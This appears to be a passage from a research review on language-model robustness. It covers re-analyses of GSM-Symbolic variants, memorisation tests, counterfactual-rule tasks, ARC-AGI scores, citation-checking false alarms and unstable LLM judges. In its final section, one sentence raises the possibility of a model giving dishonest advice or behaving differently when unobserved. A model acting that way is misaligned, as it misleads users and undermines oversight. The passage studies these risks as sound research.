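Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much a model's score varied among the 50 sets, which differed only in names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But chance alone could produce a wider gap. A model with a 79 percent chance of getting each question right would typically have a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions. Its scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, compared with the 3.0 measured for Gemma.

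The Apple team replied to this kind of criticism in a later version of the paper. They argue that someone who understands a problem solves it consistently, so a model that can solve a problem about Mia should always solve the same problem about Omar. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed on a question it had solved before, even when only the names were new. This is a fair point about reliability, but it doesn't establish that the average score fell. It resembles the finding that a new prompt template can change individual answers while the average stays the same.

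The average is uncertain because there are only 100 original questions. A score of 87 percent has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and adding more variants can't reduce it. The Apple team treated the original score as exact in its significance test. The team now accepts that the drops are not significant under its critics' assumptions, which allow for uncertainty in both scores.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the test again on 20 of the open models, which have between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. They used a mixed model, a type of regression that allows some questions to be easier than others:

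log-odds of a right answer = a + b·V + u(q)

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u(q) describes how easy template q is for the language model and is the same for the original and all its variants. The effect of changing the details is b, so the change multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^b.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the regression 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random with repeats allowed. The p-value is twice the share of fits in which b had the less common sign.

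Eight of the 20 models had a p-value below 0.05. With 20 tests, one such result is likely even if the changes have no effect, so the researchers applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. Only Microsoft's Phi-2 remained significant, with accuracy falling from 60.0 percent on the originals to 39.7 percent on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini had the second-smallest p-value, 0.013, which the correction raised to about 0.25.

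This undermines Apple's claim of a drop in every model, but it doesn't show that the other 19 were unaffected. With so few original questions, the test could easily miss a 5-point drop in a single model. In the new results, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. That pattern is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because every model answered the same questions, which the new details may have made harder.

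Some of the new scores differ from Apple's by more than 20 points. Both teams ran the same test, so these gaps do not measure the effect of changing the prompt. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the models or small details of the prompts may have differed. For the largest gaps, an error in Apple's table is more likely. Apple reports a drop of 24.4 points for Gemma 7B, compared with 0.3 in the new test. Its table gives the same variant score, 25.6 percent, for the base model and the instruction-tuned version, although the base model scored 50 on the original questions and the tuned version scored 33. The largest gaps for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B also involve base models whose published scores match those of their tuned versions.

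### Memorised answers or harder arithmetic?

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. The share of numbers below any given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. The Apple team had noticed more three-digit answers but thought the change too small to matter.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. For Mia's 4, 6 and 5, this is 0.60 + 0.78 + 0.70 = 2.08. Making one number ten times larger adds 1 to the load. In four of the eight models with a significant drop, accuracy was lower on questions with a higher load. For Phi-2, each increase of 1 in the load multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76.

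When the regression accounted for number load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The researchers take this to mean that larger numbers explain the drop in those models, but the estimates moved less than this suggests. For Phi-3.5-mini, the factor for changing the details went from 0.33 to 0.59, which removes about half of the effect on the log-odds scale. For Gemma 2B, it only went from 0.42 to 0.49, and the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.08. Larger numbers explain part of the drop, but the estimates are too uncertain to support a conclusion about the rest.

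Even rare arithmetic errors can matter, although the Apple team concluded that arithmetic was not the problem. When the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B wrote out its calculations, 98.9 percent were right on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the variants. If a question takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, those rates would give scores of 95.7 and 93.4 percent, a difference of 2.3 points. The model's total drop in the new test was 3.4 points.

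Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight affected models four other prompts. Two reworded the solved examples, with or without headings that listed the known quantities. The other two asked for a short program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on the original questions and then on the variants.

| Prompt | Phi-2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's | 60.0 → 39.7 | 69.0 → 61.1 | 55.0 → 47.4 |
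| Reworded | 45.0 → 37.0 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 21.0 → 16.6 |
| Reworded, with headings | 63.0 → 46.0 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 16.0 → 13.2 |
| Program | 63.0 → 66.6 | 68.0 → 65.8 | 48.0 → 55.1 |
| Program, with headings | 66.0 → 63.8 | 68.0 → 67.9 | 49.0 → 49.9 |

Changing the prompt affected Llama 3 8B far more than switching to the variants did. Its score on the same original questions fell from 55 to 16 percent, partly because it often gave no answer. Five of the eight models had no significant drop on the variants with any of the four new prompts. The drops were likely to shrink somewhat on any retest, because the researchers retested only the models with significant drops, and luck had probably enlarged some of those.

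Phi-2's large drop on the variants disappeared when it wrote programs to solve the questions, and the researchers suspect that weak arithmetic caused the drop. Writing programs raised its score by at least 24 points on the variants, but only from 60 to between 63 and 66 percent on the original questions. Weak arithmetic alone doesn't explain this difference, because programs should then have helped more with the original questions. Phi-2 may have memorised results for the original questions but had to calculate the new ones.

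A better way to detect memorised answers is to compare problems that a model probably trained on with similar problems that it probably didn't. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American competition problems. Of these, 164 came from the collection's training set and 115 from its test set. Twelve doctoral students made small changes, mostly to the numbers, that altered the answer but not the method.

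MetaMath-13B, a model built for mathematics, solved 32.3 percent of the original training problems but only 7.3 percent of their variants. On the test problems, it solved 5.2 percent of the originals and 7.8 percent of the variants. Harder arithmetic in the variants should have lowered the test scores too, so the drop on the training problems almost certainly reflects memorisation. Llama 3.1 8B showed a milder version of the same pattern, falling from 45.1 to 35.4 percent on training problems and rising from 24.4 to 26.1 percent on test problems. OpenAI's o1-mini scored above 93 percent on the originals and the variants in both groups.

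### Details that should make no difference

Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem doesn't change the arithmetic, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from distraction. In one of Apple's questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

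In another problem, Liam buys school supplies, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but the stronger o1-preview applied the 10 percent reduction and answered $261.90.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that ordinary training problems contain only the information needed to solve them, so models learn to use every number in a calculation. If so, this is a distribution shift in the usual sense, because people's real questions often contain irrelevant facts.

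They tried to correct the habit by putting eight solved examples in the prompt. In some prompts, the examples were versions of the same question without the extra clause. In others, they were different questions whose solutions ignored such a clause. Neither approach reliably restored the lost accuracy in the models they highlight, though a few models that were weaker on the ordinary questions did much better with the first kind of prompt.

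Some of the questions are less clear than the kiwi problem. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60, but two OpenAI models answered $39, the difference for the items that remain. A person might reasonably give the same answer, because "if" suggests that the donation matters. The paper gives no scores for people, so some of the measured distraction may reflect a sensible reading of an odd question. The re-evaluation did not include these questions, and its criticisms of the other results don't apply to them. The drops are also much larger here, at 15 points for o1-preview and over 30 for GPT-4o.

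### One puzzle, many attempts

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) asked each model a few questions many times, rather than many questions once as Apple did. Repeating each question makes it easier to rule out chance. In their puzzle, Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. They tried four combinations of numbers, none above 7, and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt.

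Most models were right less than 20 percent of the time. GPT-4o averaged 65 percent and Claude 3 Opus 43 percent, but accuracy varied widely with the numbers in the problem. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. It attempted each version 60 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

Weak arithmetic can't explain it either. When asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, the models were nearly always right. On the harder combinations, their most common mistake was to repeat the stated number of sisters and leave out Alice, so taking the most frequent of many answers doesn't help. Adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" raised average scores, but the swings remained.

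The four versions differ in order as well as in their numbers, since two mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first. In a later puzzle about overlapping groups of colleagues, only one number changes. o1-preview was right less than 60 percent of the time with one number and more than 80 percent with another. It had solved a complicated puzzle about cousins almost every time, while o1-mini nearly always failed it.

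Reasoning models do much better at these puzzles than ordinary models. *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested several reasoning models on three of the puzzles, with 100 attempts at each version. Reasoning models with 32 billion parameters clearly outperformed ordinary models with 405 billion and 671 billion, so training a model to reason evidently helped more than making it over ten times larger.

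The smaller reasoning models were still unreliable. Most had learned by distillation, imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. In one puzzle, Alice has some male and female friends who all know each other, and the question is how many female friends one of the men has. OpenThinker-32B was right nearly every time with two sets of numbers and almost never with another. A 7-billion-parameter version did worse overall. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored higher and varied much less.

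### When the familiar method no longer works

The original method still gives the right answer in all these variants except the ones with extra steps. Huang and colleagues also wrote a harder variant of each of their 279 problems, with a small edit that makes the original method fail. One problem is to find the chance that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to choose three people, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12.

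In the new version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must be consecutive, with the second speaker in the middle. If they are consecutive, the chance that the second speaker is in the middle is 1/3, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it reduced the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

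| Model | Original problems | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

All 18 models did worse when the problem needed a new method. Whether the stronger models were less sensitive again depends on the measure. From the original problems to the hardest variants, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 28 points and the stronger o1-mini's fell 16, but o1-mini's errors almost quadrupled while GPT-4o's less than doubled.

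The new problems are also harder in themselves, as both Huang and colleagues and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) note. A lower score on them therefore doesn't show that a model memorised a method. Some edits raise the degree of a polynomial, and others make the numbers so large that trying every case is impractical. Size alone can have a big effect. In *MathConstruct* (2025), a Gemini reasoning model solved nearly all the trivially small versions of ten problems it was good at, but struggled with the large ones.

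The wrong answers are better evidence. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40 percent) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. If the figure for o1-mini is typical, memorisation explains about 6 of the 16 points it lost, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only eight errors. The researchers expect memorisation to account for a larger share of errors as models improve, because stronger models make fewer ordinary slips.

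### Which gaps have closed?

By early 2025, the strongest models lost little accuracy when a problem had new names or new numbers of similar size. On the Apple questions, o1-mini did slightly better on the variants than on the originals, and o1-preview scored 3.3 points lower, which is within the uncertainty of a score based on 100 questions. Both models did well on problems with an extra clause or two. But the irrelevant clause substantially lowered o1-preview's score, and o1-mini lost accuracy when a problem needed a new method.

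None of these experiments tested the leading models of 2026. The newest OpenAI model they included was o3-mini, from January 2025, and the 2026 re-evaluation used older, smaller models because it was meant to check Apple's results. Whether current models still subtract the small kiwis is therefore an open question.

Giving models the old questions would not settle the question, because those questions have been public for more than a year and may be in the training data. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected this was true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released after their first puzzles and gave unusually consistent answers to the one about cousins. A convincing test would need unpublished problems, several attempts at each version, and people to confirm that the variants are clear and no harder than the originals.

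## Do models fail when the rules of a task change?

The familiar method for solving a problem usually still works when the names or numbers change, but it can fail every time when the rules change. For example, someone might ask a model to add in base 7, or to judge chess moves after the knights and bishops have swapped places. The prompt states the new rule, so the model has all the information it needs, but it has to follow that rule despite having trained on many examples of the usual one.

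### A sum in base 7

In ordinary numbers, each place is worth ten times the place to its right. In base 7 it is worth seven times as much, and only the digits 0 to 6 exist. So 66 means six sevens and six ones, or 48 in ordinary numbers, and 50 means five sevens, or 35. Adding them column by column takes three steps:

1. In the ones column, 6 + 0 = 6, so write 6.
2. In the sevens column, 6 + 5 makes eleven sevens. Seven of these make one forty-nine, so write 4 and carry 1.
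3. The carried 1 goes in the forty-nines column, which gives 146.

Converting back confirms the answer, since 49 + 4 × 7 + 6 = 83 and 48 + 35 = 83.

The habitual answer is 116, because ordinary addition carries at ten. The number written 116 in base 7 equals 62 in base 10. Some sums have the same answer under both rules, so they can't be used to detect the habit. For example, 12 + 13 is 25 in both bases, because no column reaches seven.

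### The same task under two rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind. It describes a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions for the task. If the task is addition and x is the pair 66 and 50, f_w(x) is 116 when w is base 10 and 146 when w is base 7. The paper calls the usual conditions the default and the changed ones counterfactual. A model that has learned addition in general should do about equally well under both.

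A model might also fail because it didn't understand the new rule. To rule this out, the researchers paired each of their 11 tasks with a much easier question that has different answers under the two rules. For instance, the number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check that the model understood |
|---|---|---|---|
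| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Name the next number |
| Programming | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | Look up an item in a short list |
| Chess openings | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | Say where these pieces start |
| Drawing with code | Object upright | Object upside down or rotated | Add a line at the top |
| Guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Name the first notes on each string |
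| SET, a card game | The number of symbols on three cards is all the same or all different | It must be neither | Judge whether three cards are valid |

In the chess task, the model had to classify the first four moves of a game as legal or illegal. A knight normally starts on g1 and can jump to f3. If it starts on the bishop's square, f1, it can't jump there, so one of the most common opening moves becomes illegal.

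Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude model and Google's PaLM 2. All four did substantially worse under the changed rules, though on most tasks they still did better than guessing. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-4 got over 95 percent of sums right in base 10 and under 20 percent in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so its failures generally didn't come from misunderstanding the rules. In the drawing task, it placed the extra line correctly for an upside-down picture but left the house beside it upright.

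GPT-4's performance depended partly on how often people write about a rule, so the difficulty of the changed tasks can't fully explain the gap. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to 10, yet the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing. GPT-4 also did better with a popular alternative guitar tuning than with rarer ones. Some changed tasks were probably harder too, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and a musician might recall a tune in its usual key before moving it to another.

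Showing GPT-4 up to 16 solved sums narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the gains had levelled off by the time it was shown 16. But models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the changed ones, which would be surprising if they had only memorised answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that models combine general methods with habits tied to the usual conditions.

### Planning with renamed actions

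Another kind of test keeps the rules but changes the words. *PlanBench* (2022) is a collection of planning problems that includes Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with an unrelated name for every action and condition.

| Disguised action | What it means in Blocksworld | When it is allowed |
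|---|---|---|
| Attack | Pick up a block from the table | The hand is empty and nothing is on the block |
| Succumb | Put the block down on the table | The hand is holding it |
| Overcome | Put the block on another one | The hand is holding it and nothing is on the other block |
| Feast | Lift a block off another one | The hand is empty and nothing is on the upper block |

The prompt also renames these conditions. An empty hand becomes "harmony", for example, and holding a block becomes "pain". To put block A on block B, a model has to "attack" A and then "overcome" A from B. The two versions have the same solutions, so they would be equally hard for a program that searches through the possible moves. This avoids the main objection to sums in other bases.

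*PlanBench* was hard for the models of its time even without the disguise. But *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8 percent of 600 ordinary problems with three to five blocks. It solved 52.8 percent of the disguised version, where earlier models had managed a few percent at best. With random names in place of real words, it solved 37.3 percent, compared with zero for earlier models. In a second planning domain, with more possible moves at each step, it scored 94 percent with the ordinary names and 52 percent with the disguised ones.

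Reasoning before answering therefore brought a large improvement, but renaming still lowered o1-preview's score by 45 points on problems with identical solutions. The new names may mislead as well as remove a familiar cue, since "attack" and "feast" have meanings of their own. Misleading meanings can't fully explain the drop, though, because random names were even harder. o1-preview also struggled with larger problems in ordinary Blocksworld, so unfamiliar names were not its only difficulty.

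### A first word that changes the answer

More recent work suggests that some models can follow an unusual rule but don't work through it carefully enough to do so. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) gave base-7 sums to small open models that had learned by imitating written solutions from larger DeepSeek models. Some of those solutions went straight to the answer, while others included checks of earlier steps.

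Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, a model with 8 billion parameters gave 116, the usual base-10 answer. It had correctly worked out that the second column gives 4 with 1 to carry, but then didn't use the 4. The researchers then made the model begin its reasoning with the word "Okay". This time it converted both numbers to base 10, added them, converted the result back, repeated the sum directly in base 7 and gave the correct answer, 146.

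On the base-7 questions, forcing the models to use this more careful style raised performance by up to 60 percent. The models could often do the arithmetic, but by default they reasoned in the short, direct style that suits ordinary sums. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the training solutions never explained why a problem suited one style better than the other, so the models learned to choose a style based on superficial cues such as the first word.

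More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when its response began with "The", but when the response began with "Okay", it reasoned for several paragraphs and answered Thessaloniki.

These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and all learned by imitation, like the models whose answers to the Alice puzzles varied widely with the numbers. The experiment shows that a model can have an ability and fail to use it, but it gives little indication of how often leading models do this.

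### Other meanings of "counterfactual"

Two more studies from 2026 use the word "counterfactual" without changing the rules of a familiar task. Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Not Taken*, tested whether models can follow what a computer program does. Here is an invented example:

```
1  def size(n):
2      if n > 10:
3          return "large"
4      return "small"
```

If n is 4, the program skips line 3. In the forward task, a model has to list exactly which lines run. In the backward task, it has to change the input so that a skipped line runs, and any number above 10 would work here. The counterfactual is the path the program didn't take, but Python's rules stay the same in both tasks.

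The researchers wrote 445 such pairs of tasks and tested 13 models. The table gives the percentage solved for the 47 most complicated programs, with one attempt and with the best of five.

| Model | Forward, one attempt | Forward, five attempts | Backward, one attempt | Backward, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 8.5 | 46.8 | 55.3 |
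| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2 | 46.8 | 83.0 | 95.7 |
| Grok-4 | 55.3 | 68.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.6 | 72.3 | 91.5 | 95.7 |

All five models did better on the counterfactual half, partly because the forward task requires every line to be right, while the backward task accepts any input that works. The low scores therefore don't show that the models find it especially hard to imagine alternatives.

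One result does look like a problem with habits. GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4 did better on the backward task overall when the researchers left out the original input and asked for an input that reached the chosen line. The same answers counted as correct in both versions, so the original input may have led the models to give answers too similar to it. Hasanov and colleagues instead say that changing a given input requires more causal reasoning than inventing one.

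Size and reasoning training didn't reliably help the open models. On the simplest programs, Qwen2.5-32B solved both halves of a pair on the first attempt 18.1 percent of the time, compared with 14.1 percent for the 72-billion-parameter version and 11.4 percent for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model the same size as Qwen2.5-32B. But on programs of medium difficulty, QwQ-32B scored 13 percent and Qwen2.5-32B scored 8 percent.

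The second study, *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), has models write essays on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 grades the essays on how clearly they connect causes to effects and how well they cover a list of expected points. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 64.62 out of 100. The scores can't show that a changed premise made any model worse, because the questions have no versions with a familiar premise for comparison. The grader and the top-scoring model also come from the same company.

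### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI benchmarks remove familiar rules altogether. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to discover the controls, rules and goal by experimenting, and they score higher if they use fewer actions.

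Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results of the year's competition, announced on 4 December. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent a year earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

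The top scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how much information the model can retain. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses OpenAI's own software, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores with different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only (%) | Earlier reasoning kept (%) |
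|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Astra generally did better with more reasoning when it had only its own notes, but the amount of reasoning made little difference when it could build on its earlier work.

Smaller systems have improved too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open Qwen model that ran on limited hardware with no internet access. It scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3. For the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, several agents wrote and tested programs to carry out the transformation, and another agent inspected and revised their solutions. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, each agent tried short bursts of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses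 it had ruled out.

These results show that the best systems can now cope with unfamiliar rules, but the games test only a narrow kind of novelty. ARC Prize points out that they behave predictably and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Developers can also practise on the public games, so the format of the test games may have been familiar by September, even though their rules were new.

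### How can a model prove a conjecture and get a simple sum wrong?

OpenAI faced a version of this puzzle in July 2026, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but did badly on ARC-AGI-3. One of those problems was the cycle double cover conjecture, the conjecture that if no single link in a network is the only connection between two parts, then some set of loops together passes along every link exactly twice.

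The test conditions largely explained this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the software kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these changes. The same model can evidently look weak or strong on the same task depending on the set-up, so its success at a proof and its failure at a puzzle contradict each other only if it worked under similar conditions on both.

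Effort is one such condition, as the base-7 sums show, and models don't always put effort where a problem needs it. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that the length of o1-preview's reasoning on Blocksworld problems did not track the number of positions that a search would have to examine. Unlike a famous conjecture, which is obviously hard, a two-digit sum looks easy and may get little reasoning.

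Checking also matters, because mathematicians, and increasingly computers, can verify a proof line by line, which lets a system discard failed attempts before anyone relies on them. A base-7 sum can be checked equally well by converting everything to base 10, but the 8-billion-parameter model did this only after the researchers changed its first word.

A check for contradictions helps only if it also affects the model's answer. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) gave GPT-4o sets of contradictory statements, such as "A is true", "A implies B" and "B is false". GPT-4o often identified the contradiction but still concluded that B was true. It gave the expected answer 56 percent of the time, though that figure depends on the researchers' convention of counting every conclusion from contradictory statements as false.

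The number of attempts can make an even larger difference. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 on each independent attempt would score 1 percent on a test that allows one attempt per question. Given k = 500 attempts, it would have over a 99 percent chance of solving the same kind of problem at least once, and a reliable checker could pick out the success. People also hear about the conjectures a model proves but seldom about those it fails to prove, while a benchmark counts every failure.

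Real attempts are less independent than this. If Claude Sonnet 4 had the same 59.6 percent chance on each of the complicated programs, it would solve 99 percent of them at least once in five forward attempts. It solved 72.3 percent, failing all five attempts on more than a quarter of the programs. Training can also make attempts more alike. Nguyen and colleagues found that training small models on one solution per problem could raise their success on the first attempt but lower the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. Starting each attempt with a different word recovered some of the loss.

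These differences remove most of the apparent contradiction, but an unsolved conjecture and an altered task also test different things. A model has no memorised proof of an open conjecture and no habits from a game it has never played, whereas a base-7 sum has a familiar base-10 answer that is wrong. Success on new problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can avoid being misled when a problem resembles an old one.

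Early reasoning models often failed when the rules of a task changed. *Recitation over Reasoning*, from 2025, reports that changing one phrase in the conditions of primary-school problems could lower the performance of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60 percent. None of the tests of altered rules described here included GPT-6 Astra or its current rivals. More effort and better checking should make such errors rarer, but strong results on conjectures and puzzle games don't measure how often they still happen.

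### Do people do any better?

A common reply is that people also do worse under unfamiliar rules. Most adults would add 66 and 50 faster and more reliably in base 10 than in base 7, and a chess player would need time to get used to swapped pieces. A lower score under a new rule therefore does not alone show that a model lacks understanding.

Wu and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest that people may do worse when time is short but could follow the new rule correctly with enough time to think and revise. This is a hypothesis, and their experiment didn't compare the models with people on the same tasks. The base-7 results suggest that this distinction between competence and performance also applies to models, since the 8-billion-parameter model got its sum right once it reasoned for longer.

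ARC-AGI-3 offers a direct comparison between people and models. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who each played around nine games in 90 minutes. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the people who completed it. GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning kept, needed fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels. The comparison may favour people, because the median leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. But it measures how quickly players learn new rules, so it is weak evidence of how well they set aside old ones.

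To settle that question, researchers would need to give people and current models the same altered tasks, with similar time and the chance to take notes. Even if people made as many mistakes, the models' errors would still matter to anyone who relies on their answers. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise argued in 2021 that matching human performance on rare events would not be enough.

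## Do these shifts affect behaviour that safety depends on?

The 2021 list was about harm, but most research on these shifts measures accuracy. A prompt that causes a model to get a few more arithmetic problems wrong does little harm by itself. The same shifts could do more harm if they changed how a model judges people's work, whether it gives honest advice, or what it does when nobody is watching.

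### Genuine papers marked as fabricated

Language models sometimes invent references that look real, and some end up in published papers. After NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 accepted papers. Conferences now screen submissions with automatic checkers, so a false alarm can lead to an honest author being accused of misconduct.

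Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested how well models distinguish genuine references from faulty ones. Their main collection has 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine, mostly to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. Each of the others contains one of 14 kinds of error, such as an invented paper, swapped authors or a title that differs from a real one by a word or two. Twelve models judged 1,119 of the references without access to a database.

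The table shows six of the models. The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming that 2 percent of references are fabricated, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference.

| Model | Fabrications caught (%) | Genuine references flagged (%) | Flags that would be correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6 | 5.0 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6 | 15.4 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6 | 16.1 | 10 |
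| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 22.8 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7 | 41.1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1 | 70.2 | 3 |

Among 1,000 references with 20 fabrications, GPT-5.1 would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 400 genuine ones.

False alarms were more common with newer papers. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate was 76 percent on 300 genuine references from 2024 and 2025, up from 41 percent, and eight of the twelve models had rates between 59.5 and 88.7 percent. These models apparently treated unfamiliar papers as fabricated.

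False-alarm rates also depended on the wording of the prompt. Kim and colleagues tested four models on 150 of the older references with four versions of the prompt, and each model's rate varied by between 10 and 37 percentage points. If the sample had the same mix as the full set, only about 70 of the references were genuine, so a change of 10 points would be about seven references and could partly be chance, but a change of 37 points is too large for that. The ranking of the models barely changed, so a conference could use it to choose a model, but not to predict how many honest authors that model would flag.

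A recent training cutoff may help, but it isn't enough to stop models from flagging genuine references. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had the latest cutoffs of the Anthropic models tested, and they flagged only 7.3 and 12.0 percent of the newer papers, almost the same as their rates on older papers that month. They may judge unfamiliar papers more carefully, or they may remember these ones from training. A test of whether Opus could name a paper's authors from its title suggested careful judgement, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary. GPT-5.4, with training data up to August 2025, flagged 22.8 percent of a set of genuine references, most of them years older than its cutoff.

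A good result can go out of date. Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on the older papers rose from 7.2 percent in May 2026 to 15.4 percent in September, under the same model name. This change was far larger than the difference between old and new papers. Kim and colleagues attribute such changes to the online services that run the models.

Access to databases didn't solve the problem either. With up to five searches per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7 percent of fabrications but also flagged 47.8 percent of genuine references, because it tended to flag a paper if even one database lacked it. Reminding models of their cutoff reduced false alarms, but mainly because the models declined to decide. The best arrangement checked references with an ordinary program first and sent only the uncertain ones to a model. It caught 99 percent of fabrications and flagged under 4 percent of genuine references, but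 it may do worse on other data because the researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark.

### Judges that change their verdicts

Researchers use model judges to grade safety tests as well as ordinary benchmarks. If a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions, the tested model can look safer or more dangerous even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

*JudgeSense*, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, measures this with 880 items and 25 judges. Each judge receives every item with two instructions that should mean the same. In one pair, the first asks if a statement is "factually correct" and the second asks if it is "accurate". A judge may also contradict itself when it receives the same instruction twice, so the researchers repeat each instruction and calculate

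loss from rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

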